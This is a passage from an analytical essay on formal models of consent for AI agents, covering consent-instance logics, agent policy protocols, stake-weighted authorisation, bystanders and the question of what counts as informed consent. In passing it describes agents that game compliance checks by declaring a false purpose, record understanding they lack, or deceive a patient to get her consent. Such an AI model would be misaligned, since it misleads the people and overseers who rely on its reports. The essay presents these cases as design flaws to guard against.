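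Withdrawal isn't on the list. Singh also doesn't define the criteria formally, since he offers them as a starting point for research. A programmer would still have to decide what counts as "mentally fit".

### The consent instance

Apeiron, Dell'Anna and colleagues (2025) model consent formally in *Model and Mechanisms of Consent for Responsible Autonomy*. They start from a person's *sovereignty*, which covers whatever she has legal or moral rights over, such as her body and possessions. Social norms protect this sovereignty. In their model, consent is an action that removes the normative consequences of infringing such a norm, for a certain purpose and under certain conditions.

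The model stores each consent as a *consent instance*:

$$\langle G,\ R,\ N,\ g_R,\ t\rangle$$

Here *G* is the giver, *R* is the receiver, *N* is the set of norms they have agreed on, $g_R$ is the goal that the receiver has stated, and *t* is the action that the receiver wants to perform. An action is itself a pair $\langle p, r\rangle$, where *p* is its effect and *r* is the resource it uses. The agreed norms normally include an authorisation and a commitment:

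$$\begin{aligned}AU&=\langle G,\ R,\ c_{det}\land\neg c_{exp},\ \langle p,r\rangle\rangle\\ CO&=\langle R,\ G,\ p,\ g_R\rangle\end{aligned}$$

The authorisation lets the receiver act from when $c_{det}$ is true until $c_{exp}$ becomes true. The commitment obliges the receiver to achieve its stated goal once it has acted. The two sides can add further norms. For example, someone lending a friend a car can forbid him to park it in a dangerous neighbourhood.

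Apeiron and colleagues set four requirements, or desiderata, for a model of consent:

- *Behavioural necessity and sufficiency*: Consent requires an observable act. If an owner has abandoned her suitcase only in her mind, a stranger who takes it has no consent to point to.
- *Uniqueness*: A consent covers one receiver, action, goal and set of norms, and changing any of them creates a new consent. A shop's recommender system violates this if it deduces from a customer's browsing that she is pregnant and starts recommending products for pregnancy.
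- *Feasibility*: The receiver must be able to reach its goal within the agreed norms. Permission to ride a motorcycle that doesn't run fails this test.
- *Temporality*: Consent lasts until some action or event ends it, however much time passes. A parent who lets her child drive the car and then falls asleep is still consenting.

Ana needs the last of these, because the clinic's agent adjusts her pump while she sleeps.

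### Facebook's Tag Suggestions

Apeiron and colleagues test the model on a case from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. An early version of Facebook's Tag Suggestions feature proposed names for the faces in users' photos. Facebook allegedly violated an Illinois law by storing biometric data for this feature without consent.

The model has two agents, Facebook (*F*) and a user (*U*). The user has sovereignty over her photo and her account. General norms therefore prohibit Facebook from scanning the photo, storing biometric data from it, or deleting the account. Her consent contains these two norms:

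$$\begin{aligned}AU&=\langle U,\ F,\ \text{uploaded}\land\neg\text{account deleted},\ \langle\text{scanned},\text{photo}\rangle\rangle\\ CO&=\langle F,\ U,\ \text{scanned},\ \text{tag suggested}\rangle\end{aligned}$$

Facebook may scan a user's photo from the moment she uploads it until she deletes her account, and it must suggest a tag once it has scanned the photo. Neither norm lifts the prohibition on storing biometric data, so Facebook commits a violation if it stores any. A record that the user "agreed to Tag Suggestions" would not have specified whether Facebook could store biometric data.

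A consent instance is always in one of seven states.

| State | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiating | The two sides are discussing the norms | Facebook asks to scan the photo and collect biometric data |
| Deferred | They fail to agree | The user refuses the collection and Facebook insists on it |
| Active | They agree | Facebook gives up the collection and the user allows the scan |
| Unrealised | The consent expires unused | The user deletes her account before the scan |
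| Renegotiate | One side withdraws | The user changes her settings before the scan |
| Honoured | The receiver fulfils all the agreed norms | Facebook scans the photo, suggests a tag and stores no biometric data |
| Violated | Someone breaks an agreed norm | Facebook scans the photo but suggests no tag |

The last example is odd, because consent usually allows the receiver to act without obliging it to succeed. If the clinic raises Ana's dose exactly as she allowed and her glucose doesn't improve, her consent still counts as violated in the model. Commitments also need deadlines. Without one, the commitment is broken in any state where Facebook has scanned the photo but hasn't yet suggested a tag. If the monitoring program checks at that moment, it marks the consent as permanently violated, even if Facebook suggests a tag later.

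"Honoured" is also a final state. Ana agreed to repeated dose changes until Friday, but as the states are defined, the first successful change seems to end her consent.

The monitoring program also misses the violation that the example is about. It checks only the agreed norms, *N*, and the ban on storing biometric data belongs to the general norms. If Facebook scans the photo, suggests a tag and secretly stores the data, the program marks the consent as honoured. The user could prevent this by adding the ban to *N*, which the model allows. There is also a smaller inconsistency in how the parties are ordered, since the definition lists the giver of consent first and the algorithms list the receiver first. A program that mixed the two orders would record that Facebook had consented to something the user wanted to do.

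Face recognition normally works by comparing a face with stored measurements of known faces. If Tag Suggestions worked this way, Facebook couldn't suggest tags without storing biometric data from some photo, so a user who allowed tag suggestions but not the storage of biometric data agreed to something impossible.

Of Singh's nine criteria, the model fully represents only visibility. It partly represents honesty, because the receiver has to state a goal, and Apeiron and colleagues allow that its real goal may differ. But when a receiver achieves the stated goal and also pursues a hidden one, the program detects this only if a norm forbids the hidden goal. The general norms could include a statutory age limit, although none of the algorithms checks for one. The model does not represent the other six criteria. Apeiron and colleagues adopt a hybrid view of consent, but the consent instance records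 only what the two sides agreed, not the giver's attitude. When Ana says yes at 03:00, the negotiation succeeds and the instance becomes active.

### When one agent accepts another's terms

Each consent instance has a single receiver, but software agents often pass work on to other agents. *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore adds a delegation flag to its own consent tuple for robots. The flag is 0 unless the person giving consent sets it to 1, so by default a robot can't pass that consent on to another robot. The tuple also lists the rooms or body regions covered and any excluded actions.

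Kadaboina (2026), in *Anumati*, looks at what happens when one software agent calls another, for example to have a dataset analysed. Login systems establish that the caller may use the service, but not whether it may keep the results or share them with a third agent. Those rules are in the service's terms, which the calling agent accepts on someone's behalf. Kadaboina notes that under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a US model law, a contract formed by a software agent binds the person it acts for, even if that person doesn't know about the contract.

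His proposal, the Agent Consent and Adherence Protocol, has three kinds of record:

- A *PolicyDocument* contains the service's terms, divided into separate permissions, prohibitions and obligations. It has a version number and a hash, a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text.
- A *ConsentRecord* contains the calling agent's response to one version. For every clause, the agent must record whether it understood the clause and whether it disputes it.
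- An *AdherenceEvent* records a decision about a single action. The agent cites the relevant clause, decides to permit, deny or escalate, and gives its reasons in ordinary language.

If the caller disputes a clause, the service blocks only the functions that the clause governs. A consent becomes *stale* when the service changes its policy or the caller's configuration changes, and the caller must then consent again.

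Kadaboina had earlier built a system that stored every version of the terms that human users accepted. The median user spent less than four seconds on the acceptance screen. The records proved that people had accepted the terms, but not that they had understood them or complied with them afterwards. He argues that software agents, by contrast, can read each clause and check it before every action.

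He tested the protocol with two agents that both used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The caller, a marketing agent, accepted a policy that prohibited keeping session data too long, combining them to profile people's behaviour, and distributing them to third parties. The check blocked the agent when it tried to combine data for "behavioural profiling", but allowed the request when it gave the purpose as "statistical analysis". The test shows that the parts work together, but the check depends on the purpose that the caller declares, so an agent that called its profiling "statistical analysis" would pass.

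This kind of acceptance has a different effect from a person's consent. Ana's consent releases the clinic from a duty, whereas the marketing agent mainly takes on restrictions when it accepts the policy, which is closer to signing a contract. The agent also has nothing of its own at stake, because the resulting duties fall on the company it works for.

An agent's operator may replace the agent's model between the acceptance and the action, and the new model may interpret "aggregation" differently. The protocol therefore stores a hash of the agent's model, tools and instructions, and requires new consent when any of them changes. A person's consent remains valid through much larger changes, as the sleeping parent shows.

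The entry "understood" is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it is the agent's own report. Kadaboina acknowledges that a dishonest agent could record that it understood a prohibition and then break it, and that a language model may interpret the same policy differently on two occasions. He argues that even a false record makes it easier to hold someone liable than no record does.

Such an exchange could leave Ana out. Suppose the research group's policy lets it keep glucose readings for two years, and the clinic's agent accepts the policy. The ConsentRecord names the clinic as the party the agent represents. Every clause has an entry and every hash matches, but the core protocol has no step that compares the policy with what Ana agreed to.

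### How often should an agent ask?

*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports the judgments of thirty experts who met in Valencia for three days in March 2026 to discuss the risks of AI agents. One theme was that current systems treat consent as a single event, while an agent's task may consist of many steps that nobody foresaw.

In one example, a user tells her agent to reserve a table at a restaurant. The agent gives her address to one provider, the booking fails, and the agent tries another restaurant. The first provider still has her address, even though she might have preferred to deal only with the second. She consented to the task but probably never thought about failed attempts.

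An agent could ask its user before every step, but Jenkins and colleagues expect people to dismiss such requests, as they do with cookie banners. They suggest that the agent could learn what its user wants and ask only when it departs from the expected path. For sensitive decisions, the system could require the user to prove their identity, or programmers could build in fixed barriers that the agent can't reason its way around. They leave open how large a departure has to be before the agent asks. They also consider it unresolved whose consent governs an agent's effects on people who never dealt with it.

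### Weighing consent by stakes

Farzulla (2026), in *The Axiom of Consent*, offers a rule for decisions that affect several people. His axiom is that nobody should be bound by a commitment they didn't authorise, with each person's standing weighted by their stake in the outcome. To formalise it, let $s_i$ be person *i*'s stake in a decision *d*, and let the *affected set* $S_d$ contain everyone whose stake is greater than zero. The decision is authorised at threshold θ if the people who consent hold at least that share of all the stakes:

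$$\text{Authorized}_\theta(d)\iff\frac{\sum_{i\in S_d}s_i\,\mathbb{1}[\text{Consent}_i(d)]}{\sum_{i\in S_d}s_i}\;\ge\;\theta$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ stands for 1 if the person consents and 0 if not.

Suppose three people appear in the photo that Alice's agent wants to post. Alice has a stake of 5, Ben 3 and Cara 2, and only Alice and Ben consent. The consenting share is

$$\frac{5+3}{5+3+2}=0.8$$

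This share passes a two-thirds threshold but fails unanimity. If Ben and Cara had consented and Alice had refused, the share would have been 0.5, and the post would have failed both tests. Counting each person equally gives two out of three in both cases, so it can't protect the person with the most to lose.

Farzulla insists that only unanimity (θ = 1) expresses the axiom. A two-thirds rule is a "relaxation" that binds some people without their authorisation. A program that posts the photo under such a rule should therefore record that it overrode Cara's refusal, not that the group consented.

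Farzulla's paper also has a formula for predicting how much friction a decision will cause, but he reports that it failed in simulations. The failure doesn't count against the authorisation rule, because that rule is a moral principle and the simulations didn't include any acts of consent.

### Who sets the stakes?

With Alice's and Ben's stakes fixed, Cara's stake *x* determines the result under the two-thirds rule:

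$$\frac{8}{8+x}\ge\frac{2}{3}\iff x\le 4$$

If Cara is hiding from a violent former partner and the photo shows where she lives, her stake might be 20, which reduces the share to about 0.29. A photo platform probably doesn't know this, and it may gain from every post. But if Cara reports her own stake, she can block any photo she dislikes by claiming a stake of 5. Farzulla suggests caps, verification and measures of exposure that others can audit, but says his framework doesn't solve the problem of exaggerated stakes. He recommends recalculating the result for every plausible set of stakes. If some pass and others fail, the program should report that the answer depends on how the stakes are measured.

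Some stakes may not fit on one scale. Farzulla points out that measuring stakes in money can leave out dignity, rights and irreversible harm. Weighting by stake also doesn't stop a crowd from outvoting one person. If a hundred people with a stake of 1 each want something that would ruin a person with a stake of 20, they still hold 83% of the total stake. Farzulla proposes that rights nobody may trade away should rule out options before anyone adds up the stakes. The rule doesn't determine which rights those are.

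### Vetoes

Under unanimity, anyone with a stake above zero has a veto, so the size of the stake doesn't matter. One person can then hold out for a better deal or block an urgent decision. Farzulla accepts that unanimity may be infeasible, and he doesn't object to lower thresholds if people acknowledge that they fall short of unanimity. In an emergency, the record should state the lower threshold, the reason for it, when it expires and what remedy there is.

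A veto also has to be usable. If Alice's agent posts the photo unless someone objects within five minutes, Cara formally has a veto but can't use it while she is asleep.

The rule fits shared decisions better than decisions about one person's body. Under a two-thirds threshold, Ana's relatives and doctors could authorise a change to her insulin pump against her will if they held two-thirds of the stakes. Under unanimity, any of them could veto a treatment she wants. Both results conflict with the fact that only Ana can waive the claim over her body.

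### Bystanders

The rule assumes that someone has already listed everyone the decision affects. For an AI agent this list can be long, and many people on it have never heard of the agent. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) points out that a user can't consent for the colleagues, relatives or visitors her agent sees and hears. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) found clearly visible effects on third parties in 30 of the artifacts it examined, but found that those people rarely got notice or a way to challenge the action.

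Asking bystanders for consent is often hard. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that someone who receives an email from an agent is affected by it and may not know that software wrote it. The agent can't solve this by emailing to ask permission, because that email would also be sent without consent. Farzulla warns against assigning people a stake of zero because they haven't complained, since the harm may be delayed or somebody may be suppressing their complaints. A program that counts missing answers as consent gets the highest possible share of consent, while counting them as refusals gives the lowest.

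*Who are you?* (2026) describes an AI system that imitates a person using their private messages. The lead author used their own archive, which contained confidences from friends and former partners, some of whom had died. Removing names gave these people some protection but made the imitation less useful. The paper proposes that messaging platforms notify the other person in a conversation, respect a refusal for that conversation, and let them revoke access later. This works for people with an account, but not for those who have died.

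Instead of asking, an agent could try to calculate whom it affects. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, measure how much influence a bystander *B* has over her own future:

$$E_B(s)=I(A_B;\,S_H\mid S_0=s)$$

This is the mutual information between the bystander's actions $A_B$ and the state $S_H$ of the world *H* steps later, which measures how much her actions reveal about that state. If she is equally likely to go left or right, and each leads to a different place, she has one bit of influence. If an assistant has put a box in her way and she ends up in the same place whatever she does, she has none. Yang and colleagues add up this influence over time and say that an assistant *disempowers* a bystander if she has less of it than she would have had with a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random.

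One study used small grid worlds in which an assistant moves boxes to increase one user's influence while a bystander pursues her own goals. Depending on the conditions, the assistant disempowered the bystander in 27% to 96% of the worlds, although nothing in its objective rewarded harming her. More capable assistants didn't always do more damage, and the rate depended strongly on the assistant's objective. The people in these worlds were simple programs that didn't adapt to the assistant, so the percentages don't apply to offices or homes.

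An agent could use the measure to decide when to stop and ask, or to estimate roughly how much a bystander has at stake. But the measure wouldn't detect every wrong. For example, it would miss an agent secretly recording a conversation if nobody ever used the recording, because the speakers would have as much influence over their future as before.

### Which actions need consent?

Apeiron and colleagues give the simplest answer. Their algorithm finds the owner of the resource that an action uses. If the agent acts for itself on its own resource, or already has the owner's authorisation, it needs no further consent. Otherwise it asks the owner. Apeiron and colleagues assume that every resource has exactly one owner and leave group ownership to future work. In the Facebook example, the photo belongs to the user who uploaded it, so the friends in it have no say over whether their faces are scanned.

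Singh's ideal would include the friends because it covers anyone the action may harm. Farzulla's affected set is wider. It also includes people who stand to gain, since they have a stake too.

| Action | Owner | Anyone it may harm | Anyone with a stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's agent posts her photo of three friends | Alice | The friends | Alice and the friends |
| A manager's agent books all the good meeting rooms | The company | The manager's colleagues | The manager and the colleagues |
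| A café's agent cuts its prices | The café | The rival café next door | The rival and the customers |
| The clinic sends Ana's readings to researchers | Ana | Ana | Ana, the researchers and her insurer |

None of the columns gives the right answer in every case. The ownership column leaves out the friends in the photo. The potential harm column gives the rival café a veto over its competitor's prices, which hardly anyone would accept. The stakes column gives Ana's insurer a say in whether she shares her own readings. Farzulla could avoid this by defining the affected set more narrowly, and he says anyone who applies the rule must justify where they draw the line.

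An action needs someone's consent when it would otherwise breach a duty to them. Knowing who owns something or who has a stake in the outcome doesn't reliably identify those duties. The rival café loses money but has no claim against lower prices, while Cara plausibly has a claim against an agent that reveals where she lives. An engineer has to supply the list of claims from law or morality before a program can decide whom to ask.

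### What the stake-weighted predicate leaves out

Farzulla's formula represents each person's consent with a single term that is either 1 or 0. He acknowledges that this doesn't distinguish enthusiastic agreement from reluctant acceptance, or from consent given because every option is unacceptable. The term records the act of consenting, but not whether that act was informed, competent, uncoerced or revocable. Farzulla calls these "constitutive questions for consent" rather than details of measurement.

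The formula also covers only one decision at a time. Farzulla observes that one party may draw up the options, another choose among them and a third carry out the choice, and that authorising one of these steps doesn't authorise the others. Ana could either share her readings or pay a higher premium. If she shared them, her entry in the formula would still be 1, even though she never agreed to have only those two options.

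## How can a world model represent being informed?

The consent predicate has a blank, *i*, for the information Ana had when she agreed. PILOT leaves it out, and Dong and Roy's logic could include it only as a label that is true or false. To fill it in, a world model has to represent what the clinic told her and how she understood it. It may also need to represent what she would have done if she had known more.

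### Four conditions

Suppose that Northfield, an invented company, funds the research group and also owns Ana's insurer. Ana would have refused to share her readings if she had known this. She can read in paragraph 14 of the consent form that Northfield funds the research, but not that it owns the insurer.

Let *M* be the list of facts that matter to the decision, which lawyers call *material* facts. "Ana was informed" could then mean any of four things:

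$$\begin{aligned}
\textit{Told}:\;& \forall f\in M\;\;\mathsf{Told}(r,g,f)\\
\textit{Believes}:\;& \forall f\in M\;\;\mathsf{B}_g f\\
\textit{Understands}:\;& \forall f\in M\;\forall h\in C(f)\;\;\mathsf{B}_g h\\
\textit{Complete}:\;& \neg\exists f\,\big(f\land\neg\mathsf{B}_g f\land(\mathsf{B}_g f\rightsquigarrow\neg\mathsf{Agrees}(g))\big)
\end{aligned}$$

Here $\mathsf{B}_g f$ means that the giver believes *f*, and *C(f)* contains *f* and whatever it implies for her in particular. The wavy arrow means "if this were so, that would be so". *Complete* therefore requires that no fact she doesn't believe would have made her refuse.

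The four conditions come apart even if we consider only the facts about Northfield.

| What happened on Monday | *Told* | *Believes* | *Understands* | *Complete* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana skips paragraph 14 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ana reads it but doesn't know that Northfield owns her insurer | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Another patient skips it, but wouldn't have minded | Yes | No | No | Yes |
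| A patient's form lacks the paragraph, but she knows all about Northfield from the news and agrees anyway | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The clinic can establish only *Told* from its own files, and *Told* is the weakest evidence that Ana was informed. It isn't always necessary either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that disclosure seems pointless when the patient is a physician who specialises in the field.

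Telling someone a fact is also an action with its own effects. According to the encyclopedia, patients can develop a side effect because they expect it, which doctors call the *nocebo* effect. Forms that list every serious risk can also become so long that patients understand less of them. So a world model in which disclosure changes only what Ana knows would miss the possible effects on her body, and it might also be wrong about what she knows.

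### Which facts are material?

The encyclopedia describes three legal standards for what goes on the list *M*. The professional standard includes whatever doctors in the field conventionally mention. The reasonable-person standard includes what a reasonable patient would find relevant. The individual standard includes what this patient would find relevant given her own values, even if they are unusual.

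An engineer could implement the professional standard as a fixed list. The reasonable-person standard requires a judgment about patients in general, and it might not require disclosing the funding of the research if few patients care about it. The individual standard requires a model of Ana herself. Koch (2024), in *Reimagining Informed Consent*, traces the reasonable-person standard in American law to *Canterbury v. Spence* and *Cobbs v. Grant*. She considers the standard inadequate for securing informed decisions and argues for a move from disclosure to comprehension.

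### Knowing every consequence

Like deontic logic, epistemic logic (the logic of knowledge) uses possible worlds, but it selects them differently. The formula $\mathsf{K}_a\varphi$, "*a* knows φ", is true if φ holds in every world that *a* can't rule out. Belief works the same way, except that beliefs can be false.

This works well for Northfield. Even after reading paragraph 14, Ana can't rule out a world where Northfield has nothing to do with her insurer, so under the logic she correctly counts as not knowing of the connection.

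It works badly for anything that follows from what she knows. Suppose the form says that the agent may raise her dose five times, by up to 10% of the current dose each time. Let *r* stand for this rule and *t* for "my dose could rise by 61%".

$$\begin{aligned}
1.\;& r\rightarrow t && \text{arithmetic, since }1.1^5\approx1.61\\
2.\;& \mathsf{K}_a r && \text{Ana read the form}\\
3.\;& \mathsf{K}_a t && \text{from 1 and 2}
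\end{aligned}$$

Arithmetic is the same in every possible world, so the dose can rise by 61% in every world where the rule holds. By the same reasoning, Ana knows every theorem of mathematics in this model. Logicians call this problem *logical omniscience*. It biases judgements about consent in the clinic's favour, because a program built on this logic can only overstate what patients have worked out.

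Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern developed *awareness logic* in the 1980s to limit the problem. It gives each person a set of sentences that she is aware of, and it defines explicit knowledge as

$$\mathsf{X}_a\varphi := \mathsf{K}_a\varphi\land\mathsf{A}_a\varphi$$

where $\mathsf{A}_a\varphi$ means that φ is in *a*'s set. If the total increase never crossed Ana's mind, *t* isn't in her set and she doesn't explicitly know it. Because the set contains sentences, it can also distinguish two descriptions that are logically equivalent.

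How much this helps depends on what "aware" means. If a sentence enters the set as soon as someone thinks of it, that person is again treated as omniscient about every sentence in the set. Suppose Ana asks herself whether her dose could rise by 61%, does the sum wrongly and decides that it couldn't. She has now thought of *t*, so under this logic she explicitly knows it. An engineer can avoid this by admitting only sentences that Ana could work out correctly in the time she had, but awareness logic doesn't determine which sentences those are. The simplest evidence is her answer to an on-screen question, such as "What is the most your dose could rise by Friday?" If she answers 10%, the program should leave *t* out.

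The formulas for *Believes* and *Understands* need the same correction. Otherwise, a program that derives beliefs in the standard way would conclude that Ana understood the dose rule as soon as she read it.

### How much does she need to understand?

Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent*, make understanding central and distinguish two senses of informed consent. In the first, it is an autonomous authorisation by a patient or research subject. In the second, it is an authorisation that is effective under an institution's rules, so a signed form may satisfy the hospital even if the patient's authorisation was not autonomous. They call for the person consenting to have "substantial understanding" both that they are authorising something and of what they are authorising.

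Millum and Bromwich, in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, think a person needs to understand just three things: that she is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she is consenting to. They interpret Faden and Beauchamp as also requiring her to understand every true proposition that would dispose her toward giving or refusing consent, a requirement close to *Complete*.

On this account, the person asking and the person consenting must share an understanding of what the consent allows. In one example, a doctor asks Vincent whether she may insert a needle into his arm for a muscle biopsy. She will use a gun needle, which is much wider than the hypodermic needle used to draw blood, and he would refuse if he knew. Whether his yes is valid depends on what each of them took "needle" to mean.

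| The doctor means | Vincent takes her to mean | He has consented to |
|---|---|---|
| A gun needle | Any medical needle | A gun needle |
| Any medical needle | A hypodermic needle | A hypodermic needle |
| A gun needle | A hypodermic needle | Nothing |

In each row, the scope of the consent is the overlap between the two readings. If $S_r$ is the set of acts that the requester means and $H_g$ is the set that the giver takes the request to cover, then

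$$\textit{Scope}=S_r\cap H_g$$

This gives a plausible answer for Ana's dose. If the clinic takes "up to 10%" to mean 10% of the current dose and Ana takes it to mean 10% of Monday's, the overlap stops at 10% above Monday's dose. But the clinic's agent can't compute this alone, because it has access only to its own half of the formula.

The best argument for the demanding view is that consent is supposed to let people act on their own values, which they can't do if they are badly wrong about what is at stake. In an example from Millum and Bromwich, Miguel has advanced lung cancer and joins an early vaccine trial. His oncologist, Dr. Llewellyn, carefully explains the risks. A week later she asks whether they worry him, and he replies that he is sure the injection is safe because she is a doctor. He knows which injection he agreed to and how to refuse it, but he never weighed the risks. The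 encyclopedia adds that a doctor who discovers such a mistake should make some effort to explain again, even if her explanation was excellent and nobody suspects fraud. The demanding view easily explains this duty, while Millum and Bromwich have to derive it from something else, such as the doctor's professional role.

Their own best argument compares two versions of the case. In one, the injection has a risk that no scientist knows about, and Miguel's consent seems valid. In the other, Dr. Llewellyn knows about a risk and withholds it, and his consent seems invalid. Miguel's understanding may be exactly the same in both, so it can't explain the difference. Millum and Bromwich conclude that the withheld risk invalidates his consent because she used it to control his decision. Roughly, such control requires a fact *f* for which

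$$\mathsf{K}_r f\;\land\;\mathsf{K}_r\,\mathsf{Matters}(f,g)\;\land\;\neg\mathsf{Told}(r,g,f)\;\land\;\neg\mathsf{B}_g f$$

The second term covers unusual preferences. If beards terrify Miguel and the lead investigator has one, Dr. Llewellyn doesn't invalidate his consent by failing to mention the beard, because she has no reason to think it matters to him. The last term covers a patient who has already learned of the withheld risk elsewhere. Dr. Llewellyn has treated him disrespectfully by withholding it, but she hasn't controlled his decision.

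This is a strong argument against using *Complete* as the test, since no trial of a new drug could pass it. It is weaker against requiring patients to understand the main known risks. Miguel would still not meet that requirement, and many people would be uneasy about injecting him again without correcting his mistake.

Millum and Bromwich's approach helps with a formal definition because it moves part of the test from the patient's mind to the requester's conduct. A clinic can usually find out what its own staff knew about a risk more easily than what Miguel understood.

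The formulas also need to distinguish ignorance from error. Someone who has never thought about a risk doesn't believe that it exists ($\neg\mathsf{B}_g f$), but Miguel believes that it doesn't exist ($\mathsf{B}_g\neg f$). *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs and Ignorance* argues that neither ignorance nor false belief compromises a person's autonomy, and it attributes to Arnon Keren and Ori Lev the view that false beliefs do but ignorance doesn't. A consent record with a single tick box for "informed" can't show whether a person is ignorant of a risk or mistaken about it.

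### Would she have refused?

*Complete* also raises a technical problem because it is counterfactual. Ana didn't know about Northfield, so nobody observed what she would have done if she had. Epistemic logic describes the worlds she can't rule out but not how she chooses, so a world model needs a model of her choices to evaluate the wavy arrow.

Suppose, with invented weights, that Ana agrees whenever her reasons add up to more than zero. Avoiding a higher premium counts for 6, helping research for 2 and losing some privacy for −1. Learning about Northfield would count for −9.

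$$6+2-1=7>0\qquad\text{but}\qquad 7-9=-2<0$$

So she agrees without the fact and would refuse with it. But the formula tests one fact at a time, and facts can combine. If two missing facts count for −4 each, learning either one alone leaves the sum at 3 and she still agrees, but learning both brings it to −1 and she would refuse. Under the formula, neither fact is decisive.

Facts can also cancel each other out. Suppose Ana doesn't know about Northfield or that the study may lead to a treatment for her own complications, which would count for 5. Learning only about Northfield would make her refuse, so *Complete* is false. But if she knew everything, the sum would be 7 − 9 + 5 = 3, and she would agree. The engineer has to decide whether valid consent requires that no combination of the missing facts would have changed her mind, or only that all of them together wouldn't have. The stricter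 version takes a lot of computation to check, since twenty missing facts have more than a million combinations.

The answer may even depend on how Ana imagines finding out. She could learn that Northfield owns her insurer from a line in a form or from a newspaper scandal, and perhaps only the scandal would put her off. The clinic can avoid some of this guesswork by asking her beforehand whether she minds who funds the research.

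### What do trial participants understand?

Clinical trials have unusually careful consent procedures, so they show how well disclosure works under good conditions. In *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades*, Tam, Huy and colleagues (2015) combined 103 studies covering 135 groups of participants. They estimated that 75.8% of participants understood that they could withdraw at any time, 74.7% understood the nature of the study, and 74.7% understood that taking part was voluntary.

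Trial design is harder to understand. *Assessment of the understanding of informed consent including participants' experiences* cites a review in which only about half of participants understood randomisation, the assignment of treatments by chance. According to *Patient understanding and acceptability of an early lung cancer diagnosis trial*, Tam and colleagues found that understanding of randomisation and placebos had not improved in thirty years. The lung cancer trial's researchers also found that some of their own patients thought doctors had chosen their group for medical reasons.

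These figures describe one topic at a time, and a valid consent may require several. If the three estimates from Tam and colleagues applied to the same people, the share who understood all three topics could be anywhere between

$$75.8+74.7+74.7-200=25.2\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad 74.7\%$$

If only half understand a fourth topic, the lower bound falls to zero. *The reality of informed consent*, another systematic review, concludes that only a small minority of patients clearly understood every aspect of their consent.

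On the demanding view, a large share of trial participants may therefore not have validly consented. The minimal view is much easier to satisfy, since people can consent to an injection without understanding randomisation. But they must still know how to refuse, and about a quarter apparently didn't know that taking part was voluntary. Some of them may have known when they signed and forgotten before researchers asked. If the rest didn't realise they could say no, their consent fails even the minimal test.

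Poor understanding isn't inevitable. In the study on understanding of research into diabetes in pregnancy, all the participants understood randomisation, and 83% understood their right to withdraw. They also rated their own understanding highly, at about 92 on average. Although the two measures roughly agreed in that study, self-ratings aren't a safe substitute for a test, because someone like Miguel would probably also say that he understood.

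### Do lay people think deception defeats consent?

Philosophers and courts usually say that consent obtained by fraud isn't valid. In *Commonsense Consent*, Sommers (2020) surveyed American adults online to test whether ordinary people agree. In each story in the surveys, someone will agree to a proposal only if a condition is met, and the other person lies about whether it is.

In one story, a patient would refuse ankle surgery if he had to pay for it, and his doctor falsely tells him that his insurance covers it. Ninety-seven respondents rated his consent on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 67, and the most common answer was 100. In another, a woman refuses to sleep with married men, and a man lies to her about being married. A hundred respondents rated her consent 77 on average, but they still rated the man's behaviour 85 out of 100 for wrongness. Sommers found the same pattern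 for police searches, medical research and the sale of a house, and she repeated five of the stories with a nationally representative sample.

To test whether respondents used "consent" simply to mean that the person said yes, Sommers compared the lie about being married with a threat to reveal an embarrassing secret. People in a pilot test had judged the lie and the threat about equally wrong. The person says yes in both stories, but the average consent rating was 76 for the lie and 31 for the threat.

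She also tested whether getting consent by lying changes how much punishment people think the liar deserves. A patient will have surgery on one foot, and the surgeon offers to remove a bunion from the other. In one version, the patient refuses because her insurance won't pay, and he operates anyway. In the other, he lies about the insurance and she agrees. The 101 respondents thought he deserved less punishment for operating against her wishes when he had lied to get her agreement (5.0 out of 7) than when she had refused (6.2). Their average rating of her consent was 42 after the lie and 8 after the refusal.

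This experiment also weakens the main result. A rating of 42 is below the midpoint, and 60% of those who read about the lie would have found the surgeon liable for battery, which means touching someone without authorisation, compared with 69% of those who read about the refusal. That difference was not statistically significant. Lay people therefore seem to think that a yes given under deception carries some weight, but not always enough to authorise the act.

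The subject of the lie matters as well. Sommers gave 604 people stories in which the victim cared more about something peripheral to the act than about the act's central features. In one, Brett volunteers for a medical demonstration because he wants students to learn, and he doesn't much care which part of his body the professor examines. People thought a lie about the body part undermined his consent more than a lie about whether the students would learn anything. They seem to treat certain features as essential to an act, whatever the person consenting cares about. In *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation*, Sommers (2023) looked for an independent measure of which features are essential. A linguistic test based on the word "by", as in "he did one thing *by* doing another", predicted people's judgments of consent, but a test of what someone was "basically doing" did not.

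Other experiments find that lay people separate the wrongness of a lie from its effect on an agreement. In *Does It Matter What People Lie About?*, Jung, Krebs and Leszczyńska presented common negotiation lies to 832 German students and 885 people in Germany, Italy and the United States. Participants were generally more likely to call a lie immoral than to think it should let the deceived party cancel the contract.

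### A specification in everyday words

An engineer might write a safety specification in plain English, such as "never share a patient's data without her consent", and let a survey panel or a language model judge individual cases. If the judges use "consent" as Sommers's respondents did, the specification has a large gap. The clinic's agent could falsely tell Ana that Northfield has nothing to do with the study. Her readings would still go to the research group for research, so the judges might well consider the lie peripheral and find that she consented.

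Lay usage is close to Millum and Bromwich's minimal requirement for understanding, because both depend on whether the person knew which act she was agreeing to. But Millum and Bromwich add a separate rule about disclosure, which lay usage lacks. In *Lies, Control, and Consent*, they use that rule to explain why deception invalidates consent to sex.

Sommers's respondents strongly condemned such lies, though they didn't use the word "consent" to express the objection. The engineer could therefore write two rules, one requiring consent and the other prohibiting the agent from deceiving anyone to get it. Lay opinion would support both. The second rule should also cover deliberate omissions, which Sommers's stories didn't include.

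### When an AI system chooses the facts

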